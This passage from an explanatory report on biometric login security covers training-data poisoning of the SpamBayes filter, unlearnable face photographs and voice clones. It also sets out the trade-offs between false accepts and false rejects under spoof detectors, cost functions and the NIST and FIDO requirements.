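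The measured slowdowns come from language and translation systems. They are good evidence that the mechanism works, but only weakly indicate how much an attacker could slow a biometric login.

### Poisoning a spam filter

The clearest early measurements of spoiled training come from SpamBayes, a filter that learns from messages labelled as spam or ham (legitimate mail). In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the taxonomy, studied an organisation that regularly retrains the filter on its users' incoming mail. The attacker can put any text in a message but has little control over the headers. The attacker's messages enter the training data correctly labelled as spam.

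The attack works because SpamBayes judges a message by its words. Roughly, it gives each word the score

s/(s + h),

where s is the share of spam that contains the word and h is the share of ham that does. Suppose "meeting" appears in 2 of 5,000 spam messages and 50 of 5,000 ham messages. Its score is about 0.04, which suggests ham. If the attacker adds 100 spam messages containing the word, s rises from 0.04% to 2% and the score rises to 0.67. A message announcing a meeting now looks more like spam.

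An attacker who knows only the victims' language can do this to almost every word at once. In a dictionary attack, each message contains a whole dictionary. Nelson and colleagues used an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussion groups. They tested both on a public collection of more than 92,000 emails, based on mail from the energy company Enron.

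With 101 attack messages in a training set of about 10,000, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The researchers judged that most users would gain nothing from the filter at that level. The Usenet list did more damage than the dictionary because it contained slang and common misspellings. The attacks had little effect on how the filter classified spam, so they violated availability with almost no effect on integrity.

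The attacker controlled 1% of the messages but a much larger share of the words. At 2% of messages, the Usenet attack added 6.4 times as many words as the original training set contained. Rejecting extremely long emails might therefore stop this version, although an attacker could send shorter ones and accept a weaker effect.

A focused attack tries to block one particular message. The researchers give the example of a contractor who doesn't want a customer to receive a competitor's bid. The contractor sends spam containing words likely to appear in the bid, such as the names of the competitor's products and employees.

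The test used 20 legitimate emails as targets and a clean inbox of 5,000 messages. With 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of the target's words changed its classification 60% of the time. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. Twenty targets are too few for precise estimates, but enough to show that the attacker doesn't need to know the whole message.

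### Rejecting harmful training data

Nelson and colleagues proposed the RONI defence, which tests each message before the filter learns from it:

1. Draw a small training set of 20 messages and a validation set of 50 from the existing mail.
2. Train the filter on the 20 messages, once with the new message and once without it.
3. Compare how many validation messages each version classifies correctly.
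4. Repeat with five different draws and average the difference. If the new message does too much harm, leave it out of the training data.

In a preliminary test, RONI caught every dictionary attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. On average, training on a dictionary message reduced the number of ham messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8, while training on an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. Any cut-off between those two numbers separates the two kinds of message. The small sample leaves some doubt about false alarms, since a defence that wrongly rejected 2% of ordinary spam would still have about a 9% chance of rejecting none of 120.

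RONI could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam. A focused attack harms one message that has not arrived yet and may not affect the messages in the validation set, whereas a dictionary attack harms legitimate mail in general, so the harm appears in almost any validation set.

A bank that tested its voice login only for average accuracy after each update could miss an attack on one customer's template. To catch it, the bank would have to check each customer's template against that customer's past recordings.

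The researchers also tried to repair the filter by choosing new thresholds after each round of training. This can work if an attack raises the scores of spam and ham together, because spam may still score higher than ham. Under the dictionary attack, the filter no longer labelled any ham as spam. But it labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the messages, so users would have had to sort it from their legitimate mail themselves.

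There is some evidence that poisoning can also damage a voice login. In *SyntheticPop*, Jamdar and Belman (2025) attacked a login that checks for a live speaker by detecting the small pops that breath makes in a microphone. They added artificial pops to fake recordings and poisoned 20% of the training data. Accuracy fell from 69% to 14%, whereas switching labels alone reduced it to 37%. This is good evidence of damage, although the login was not very accurate to begin with. Overall accuracy doesn't separate refused customers from accepted fakes, so the result gives little indication of how much of the damage was loss of access.

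### Photographs that spoil a model's training

People can also spoil training data to avoid being recognised, by altering their photographs as the owners of point clouds alter theirs. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) calls these photographs "unlearnable examples" and distinguishes them from privacy filters, which alter a photograph so that an existing model can't recognise the person in it.

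The usual method adds faint noise that makes training too easy. If x_i is a photograph of person y_i, the method looks for noise δ_i and model settings θ that together minimise

Σ L(f_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i),

where f_θ is the model, L measures its error, and no pixel may change by more than a small limit. An ordinary adversarial example increases the model's error, but this noise reduces it. Suppose every photograph of Alice carries the same faint texture. A model can recognise Alice in the training pictures by the texture alone, so it learns little about her face. When it later sees an unaltered photograph of her, the texture is missing and it fails.

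*Unlearnable Faces* (Oh, Park and Lee, 2026) reports that this protection often disappears before training begins. A company that collects photographs usually crops each one to the face and resizes it. Cropping removes any noise outside the face, and resizing blurs the fine noise that remains. The paper's method, LPID, simulates both steps when designing the noise, so the noise forms coarser patterns that survive them.

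They tested it by training face recognisers on pictures of 25 people, where random guessing would be right about 4% of the time:

| Protection of the training photographs | Recogniser's accuracy on unaltered faces |
|---|---|
| None | 72.8% |
| Earlier method, noise over the whole photograph | 70.1% |
| Earlier method, noise on the face only | 37.0% |
| LPID | 6.8% |
| LPID, with JPEG compression before the crop | 20.8% |

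In a separate test without cropping or resizing, the earlier method reduced accuracy to 7.4%, so those two steps explain most of its failure. LPID also held accuracy between 4.4% and 9.1% against four different network designs. Compression is a more serious problem, because social networks commonly compress uploaded pictures. Oh and colleagues tested a quality setting of 85, at the mild end of the range they give for such sites, so stronger compression might weaken the protection further.

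The test also assumes that the company trains its recogniser from scratch on the protected photographs. Many companies could instead use an extractor already trained on other people's faces, and make a template from a single picture. Noise designed to disrupt training may do little to prevent that, because such an extractor can recognise people whose pictures it never trained on. In the closed group of 25 people, a model has to learn from someone's pictures to recognise them.

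Unprotected photographs are another weakness, because someone who protects every new photograph may still have years of old ones online. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. A model trained on a clean half of the data was right 91.16% of the time. Adding the other half, which existing methods had made unlearnable, raised accuracy to 92.51%, so the altered pictures had become slightly useful again. The paper proposes noise that stays effective in such mixtures, but no noise can remove what a model learns from clean pictures.

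Researchers have applied the idea to voices too. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) lists HiddenSpeaker, a 2024 method aimed at speaker verification. *SafeSpeech* (2025) instead protects recordings against speech synthesis, so that a program trained on them cannot produce a good clone of the speaker's voice. *SafeSpeech* distinguishes this from data poisoning because the protection is not meant to affect a model's use of other, authorised recordings. If the protection holds, a thief can't use the customer's recordings to make a good clone, which helps to keep an impostor out of the customer's account. The attack on the availability of the thief's cloning model therefore helps to protect the integrity of the model that verifies the customer's voice.

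## Why protection against false accepts produces false rejects

A bank cannot count on its customers to protect recordings of their voices, so it has to defend the login. Most defences that turn away impostors also turn away some genuine users, but how many varies widely. Checking new evidence, such as whether a voice is synthetic, usually turns away far fewer genuine users than requiring a closer match.

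### Raising the threshold

In the integrity attack on the invented voice login, moderately good clones raised impostors' average score from 0 to 1.81 and the false accept rate (FAR) from 0.1% to 10%. To bring FAR back to 0.1%, the bank has to raise its threshold by the same 1.81, from 3.09 to 4.90. Genuine scores still average 4.97, so the false reject rate (FRR) becomes

FRR = Φ(4.90 − 4.97) = Φ(−0.07) = 47%.

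Before the change, 3% of genuine attempts failed. If clones scored exactly as the customer does, the bank could reach a false accept rate of 0.1% only by rejecting 99.9% of genuine attempts.

Real voice clones can score close to genuine recordings. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested three cloning programs, supplied with 10 to 30 minutes of the victim's speech, against a speaker verifier with a FAR of 0.01%. The clones' average cosine similarity to the victim's template was above 0.55, while genuine recordings typically scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A threshold that kept out most of the clones would therefore have to be near the bottom of the genuine range or inside it.

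### Choosing a threshold by its cost

Whether a bank should accept a 47% refusal rate depends on how often impostors call and what each error costs. If w is the share of attempts that come from impostors, C_FA the cost of a false accept and C_FR the cost of a false reject, then

expected cost per attempt = w × C_FA × FAR(t) + (1 − w) × C_FR × FRR(t).

Speaker recognition researchers call this the detection cost function. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a bank that expects 99% of login requests to come from account holders. Refusing those customers may cost the bank more in total than fraud does, even if each fraud costs far more than each refusal.

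The cost is lowest at the threshold where a small increase would save exactly as much on false accepts as it added in false rejects. For the login under attack, this works out to

t = 3.39 + ln[w × C_FA / ((1 − w) × C_FR)] / 3.16,

where 3.39 is the midpoint between the clones' average score and the customers', and 3.16 is the distance between them. The table uses the same prices as before, £1,000 for a false accept and £1 for a false reject, and assumes that every impostor has a clone.

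| Share of attempts that are hostile | Best threshold | FAR | FRR | Cost per 1,000 attempts | Cost if the threshold stays at 3.09 | Cost at 4.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.66 | 20% | 1.0% | £30 | £40 | £472 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.39 | 5.7% | 5.7% | £114 | £130 | £473 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.12 | 1.0% | 20% | £300 | £1,033 | £477 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.88 | 0.1% | 46% | £525 | about £10,050 | £525 |

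Restoring the old FAR is therefore the right response only if about one attempt in ten is hostile. If only one in 10,000 is hostile, the bank would do better to lower its threshold slightly, even though it would then accept more of the few impostors who call. Many managers would find that hard to defend after a theft, and they might reasonably argue that £1,000 understates the damage a stolen account does to a bank's reputation.

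The bank also has to guess w, because it does not know how many of its accepted callers were impostors. Kinnunen and colleagues call these shares subjective, meaning that they reflect what the operator expects. An attacker can influence that expectation by placing calls with cloned voices. Suppose these calls raise the hostile share from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. Even if none of them gained access to an account, a bank that followed the formula would raise its threshold from 3.39 to 4.88 and refuse 46% of genuine attempts instead of about 6%.

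### Adding a detector for spoofs

A bank can instead place a liveness detector in series with the matcher, so that a caller has to pass both.

The detector makes two kinds of error, each with a standard name:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of spoofs that the detector takes for genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of live users that it takes for spoofs.

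The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) instead covers the detector and the matcher together.

Suppose a detector refuses 5% of live users. The matcher then refuses 3% of those who remain, so the share of genuine attempts that fail is

0.05 + (1 − 0.05) × 0.03 = 0.0785, or 7.85%.

Out of 10,000 genuine attempts, 785 now fail instead of 300. If the same detector misses only 1% of clones, FAR under the attack falls from 10% to 0.1%. The higher threshold brought FAR equally low, but with about six times as many refusals. The detector does better because the matcher measures similarity to the customer, and a clone is made to resemble the customer.

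Both calculations assume that the detector and the matcher err independently. This hardly matters for the refusals, which would total 8% if the two never refused the same customer and 5% if the detector refused everyone the matcher refuses. It matters much more for the clones, because the best-made ones may deceive both programs. If every clone that slipped past the detector also matched, FAR would be 1%, ten times the estimate. Kinnunen and colleagues make the same assumption, mainly because it lets one company measure the matcher and another measure the detector.

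### How many live users detectors refuse

The US Department of Homeland Security has tested commercial face liveness detectors on volunteers. Paravision had the lowest combined error rate, refusing 0.3% of genuine users (its BPCER) and missing 3.3% of spoofs (its APCER), according to a company announcement in Biometric Update's *Paravision scores leading combined error rate in DHS S&T's liveness detection demo*. The runner-up's two error rates added up to 8.5%. Adding them treats a refused customer and a missed spoof as equally bad, which few banks would do. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reported that a detector from ID R&D caught every spoof in the same test and kept its BPCER within the 3% limit on both Android phones.

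These are the leaders, and most products do worse. In a later round of government tests, performance varied widely among products (Biometric Update, *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*). Howard and colleagues found that commercial detectors became significantly less reliable in difficult settings such as low light. Performance also depends on the type of spoof. In the 2023 test by Ngan and colleagues, only three algorithms refused fewer than 5% of genuine users when the spoofs were realistic silicone masks (Biometric Update, *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification*).

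For telephone banking, the most realistic measurements come from Microsoft. Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, had 80 people play customers and fraudsters in calls to bank agents. The fraudsters used ten speech synthesis programs, and either fed the synthetic voice directly into the call or played it through a loudspeaker. With the detector set to flag 1% of genuine recordings, it caught 88.2% of the injected fakes and 76.3% of the ones played aloud. (The paper calls that 1% "FAR", short for false alarm rate. In a login's terms it is a source of false rejects.)

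Placing a detector this good in front of the invented login would cut the clones' success rate from 10% to 1.2% if attackers injected them, or to 2.4% if they played them through a loudspeaker. FRR would rise only from 3% to 4%, whereas raising the threshold enough to reach 1.2% would push FRR to about 18%.

Delgado and colleagues also reduced missed fakes without flagging more genuine callers by training detectors on fakes that had passed through real phone calls. This helped more than switching to a much larger model. So a bank can sometimes improve integrity with better data instead of inconveniencing more customers. But a detector with a low equal error rate (EER) can still miss many fakes at other settings. On most of the ASVspoof 5 recordings, the team's preferred detector had an EER of 3.8% but missed 33.8% of the fakes at the 1% setting.

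Newer detectors have much lower reported EERs on that benchmark. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a vendor's paper, cites a public leaderboard on which four commercial products score between 0.38% and 0.79%, while the best entry in the 2024 challenge scored 2.59%. At error rates this low, the trade-off almost disappears on those recordings. That is less certain for a bank's own calls, because earlier detectors performed badly on unfamiliar collections of speech.

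### One cost for the matcher and the detector

A detector can also do more harm than good. To find out when, Kinnunen and colleagues extended the detection cost function to cover both programs. *t-DCF* (2018) had introduced an earlier version, with telephone banking as one of its cases. The tandem detection cost function adds up three losses:

cost = C_FR × π_gen × [B + (1 − B) × FRR]
+ C_FA × π_imp × (1 − B) × FAR
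+ C_spoof × π_spoof × A × S.

π_gen, π_imp and π_spoof are the shares of attempts made by genuine users, ordinary impostors and impostors with spoofs. A is the detector's APCER, B is its BPCER, and S is the share of spoofs that the matcher alone would accept. The first line accounts for every refused genuine user, whether the matcher or the detector refused them. The other two account for ordinary impostors and spoofs that get past both programs.

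Kinnunen and colleagues weight a false accept ten times as heavily as a false reject. The table applies their weights to the invented login, where the matcher accepts 10% of clones. The strict detector refuses 5% of live users and misses 1% of clones. The lenient detector refuses 1% of live users and misses 11.8% of clones, as Microsoft's detector did against injected speech. The totals are per 1,000 attempts, with each refused customer counted as 1.

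| Share of attempts that use a clone | No detector | Strict detector | Lenient detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 77 | 40 |
| 5% | 79 | 74 | 43 |
| 20% | 225 | 64 | 55 |

When clones are rare, the strict detector nearly doubles the cost because it turns away many customers to stop a handful of thieves. The lenient one breaks even. Kinnunen and colleagues found the same pattern in entries to the ASVspoof challenges and concluded that a bank expecting no spoofs should not use a detector. The cost of a false accept matters just as much. If it were £1,000 instead of £10, the strict detector would pay for itself once about one attempt in 2,000 used a clone.

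Researchers usually divide this cost by the cost of accepting everybody or the cost of refusing everybody, whichever is lower. A result of 1 means that the login is no better than one that makes the same decision for everyone.

ASVspoof 5 used a variant, the architecture-agnostic detection cost function (a-DCF), which treats the whole login as one box. With the weights that Wang and colleagues chose,

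a-DCF = 1.58 × FRR + 0.16 × FAR + 0.84 × IAPAR.

The organisers' matcher scored 0.687 without a detector. The best entry, which could use outside data, scored 0.076.

A detector adds few errors when the spoofs are easy for it to recognise. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a matcher and a detector built on one shared speech model. The system multiplies their scores, so a caller needs a good result from both. On SpoofCeleb, a collection of celebrities' voices and clones of them, the detector was almost perfect, with an EER of 0.03%. The combined login had an EER of 3.24%, no worse than the matcher's 3.65% against ordinary impostors. On ASVspoof 5, the detector's EER was 3.60%, and the combined EER rose to 5.23%, compared with 4.27% for the matcher.

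Scores like these can get much worse on unfamiliar data. The system in *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) was trained on SpoofCeleb and scored 0.0375 there, but 0.40 on ASVspoof 5. A score of 0.40 could mean the system refused 25% of genuine users, accepted 48% of spoofs, or did some mixture of the two. A bank would need to know which, but couldn't tell from the a-DCF.

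Most published costs are also minimums, calculated at the threshold that worked best on the test data, but a bank has to choose its threshold before it meets the attack. Kinnunen and colleagues measured the difference for one of the two best detectors of synthetic speech from the 2019 challenge. Its normalised cost was 0.037 with the threshold chosen in hindsight and 0.326 with a threshold set on other attacks. The difference was negligible for replayed recordings, probably because they all came from a single simulation, so the new attacks resembled the old ones.

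### What the standards require

Standards bodies set separate limits on the errors instead of combining them into a cost. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the final SP 800-63B-4, and version 4.1 of the FIDO Alliance's biometric requirements use these limits:

| Rules | Ordinary impostors accepted | Genuine users refused | Spoofs accepted (IAPAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 0.01% | 5% (recommended) | 7% (recommended) |
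| FIDO BioLevel 1 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| FIDO BioLevel 1+ | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
| FIDO BioLevel 2 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| FIDO BioLevel 2+ | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |

NIST makes only the first of its three limits compulsory. A login that rejected 20% of its users could still comply if it offered them the required non-biometric alternative, so the rules put integrity ahead of availability. NIST also requires spoof detectors for face logins and recommends them for fingerprint and iris logins.

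NIST's ban on voice comparison covers US government services, so a private bank may keep using voice logins. The FIDO Alliance still has a procedure for testing voice logins against spoofs.

NIST's match limit applies to every demographic group, and the operator must use one fixed threshold for everyone. The threshold must therefore be high enough to meet the limit in the group whose members are hardest to tell apart. If impostors in one group scored 0.3 higher on average in the invented login, the threshold for a FAR of 0.01% would rise from 3.72 to 4.02. The share of genuine users refused would then rise from 10.6% to 17% in every group whose genuine scores still averaged 4.97.

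The FIDO Alliance's document contradicts itself about which levels require a FAR of 0.01%. Its table of criteria, which this report follows above, assigns that limit to levels 1+ and 2+, while a later paragraph assigns it to 2 and 2+. The table is more plausible, because level 2 requires only 25 test subjects, who form 300 pairs, far too few to establish a rate of one in 10,000. At levels 1 and 2 the vendor must instead supply its own data showing a FAR of 0.01% with an FRR of 5% or less.

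The spoof test must use the same fixed threshold as the other two tests. Its limit applies separately to each of 14 types of fake, so a detector can't make up for a weakness against masks by catching every printed photograph.

The document's revision history shows the trade-off on a small scale. Early drafts allowed up to 3% of genuine attempts to fail and up to 20% of spoofs of most types to succeed. In 2020 the FIDO Alliance lowered the spoof limit to 7% and, in the same revision, raised the limit on failed genuine attempts to 5%.

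### Second factors and fallbacks

NIST requires a physical device, such as a registered phone, alongside a biometric. This reduces the need for a strict threshold, because an impostor must have the device as well as fool the matcher. Suppose only 1% of the impostors with clones also have the customer's phone. The bank can leave its threshold at 3.09, where the matcher accepts 10% of clones, and 10% × 1% = 0.1% of these impostors get in.

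Requiring the phone also causes some refusals. If customers are without it 1% of the time, total refusals rise from 3% to 4%, still far below 47%. The arithmetic assumes that impostors who have the phone are no more likely than others to sound like the customer, but a twin who lives in the same house could have both the phone and a similar voice.

A fallback has the opposite effect. It gives a customer who fails the biometric check another way in, so it reduces false rejects, but it also gives an impostor another chance to be accepted. The simplest fallback is a second try at the same check. If failures were independent, this would cut refusals from 7.85% to 0.6% and roughly double an impostor's chances, though a customer with a sore throat will probably fail twice. Enrolling a second finger has a similar effect. The FIDO Alliance calculates the FAR for B enrolled fingers as 1 − (1 − FAR)^B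 and caps the result at 1 in 10,000, so a product with a FAR of 1 in 50,000 per finger may enrol up to five.

Fallbacks outside the biometric system are riskier. Kamel and colleagues point out that voice logins typically send refused customers to PINs, security questions or human agents, which brings back the weaknesses that the voice login was supposed to remove. Suppose 95% of genuine customers can answer the bank's security questions, and so can 5% of impostors. With the threshold at 4.90, the fallback rescues most of the refused customers, and total refusals fall from 47% to 2.4%. But an impostor who fails the voice check goes on to the same questions, so the share who get in rises from 0.1% to

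1 − (1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.05) = 5.1%.

Almost all of that comes from the questions. Even if the bank's voice check were perfect, impostors would still get in 5% of the time. Nearly half of the bank's customers would be using the questions too, so staff would have little reason to suspect someone who did.

The following table compares the defences against the same clones. In the last row, the customer needs the phone for the fallback too.

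| Defence | Impostors accepted | Genuine attempts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (threshold 3.09) | 10% | 3% |
| Threshold raised to 4.90 | 0.1% | 47% |
| Strict spoof detector | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Phone | 0.1% | 4.0% |
| Threshold of 4.90, with security questions as a fallback | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| Phone, with security questions as a fallback | 0.15% | 1.1% |

The system in the last row refuses the fewest genuine users and keeps out nearly as many impostors as the strictest defences. The fallback questions are as weak as before, but only the 1% of impostors who have the phone get to try them. A fallback is therefore much safer when it replaces only the biometric check and leaves the second factor in place.

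NIST requires a PIN that unlocks the phone's stored key to have at least four characters and recommends six. One guess at a random four-digit PIN has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the same as NIST's limit for a false match. A thief's chance may be higher in practice, because people rarely choose their PINs at random and the thief may get several guesses.

Replacing the phone itself is harder to do safely. If a bank texts a code to the customer's number, a thief who persuades the phone company to move that number to a new SIM card will receive the code. NIST classes codes sent by text or voice call as "restricted". An operator that uses them must also offer an unrestricted alternative, and should check for signs of risk, such as a recent SIM change, before sending a code. NIST prohibits operators from sending login codes by email.
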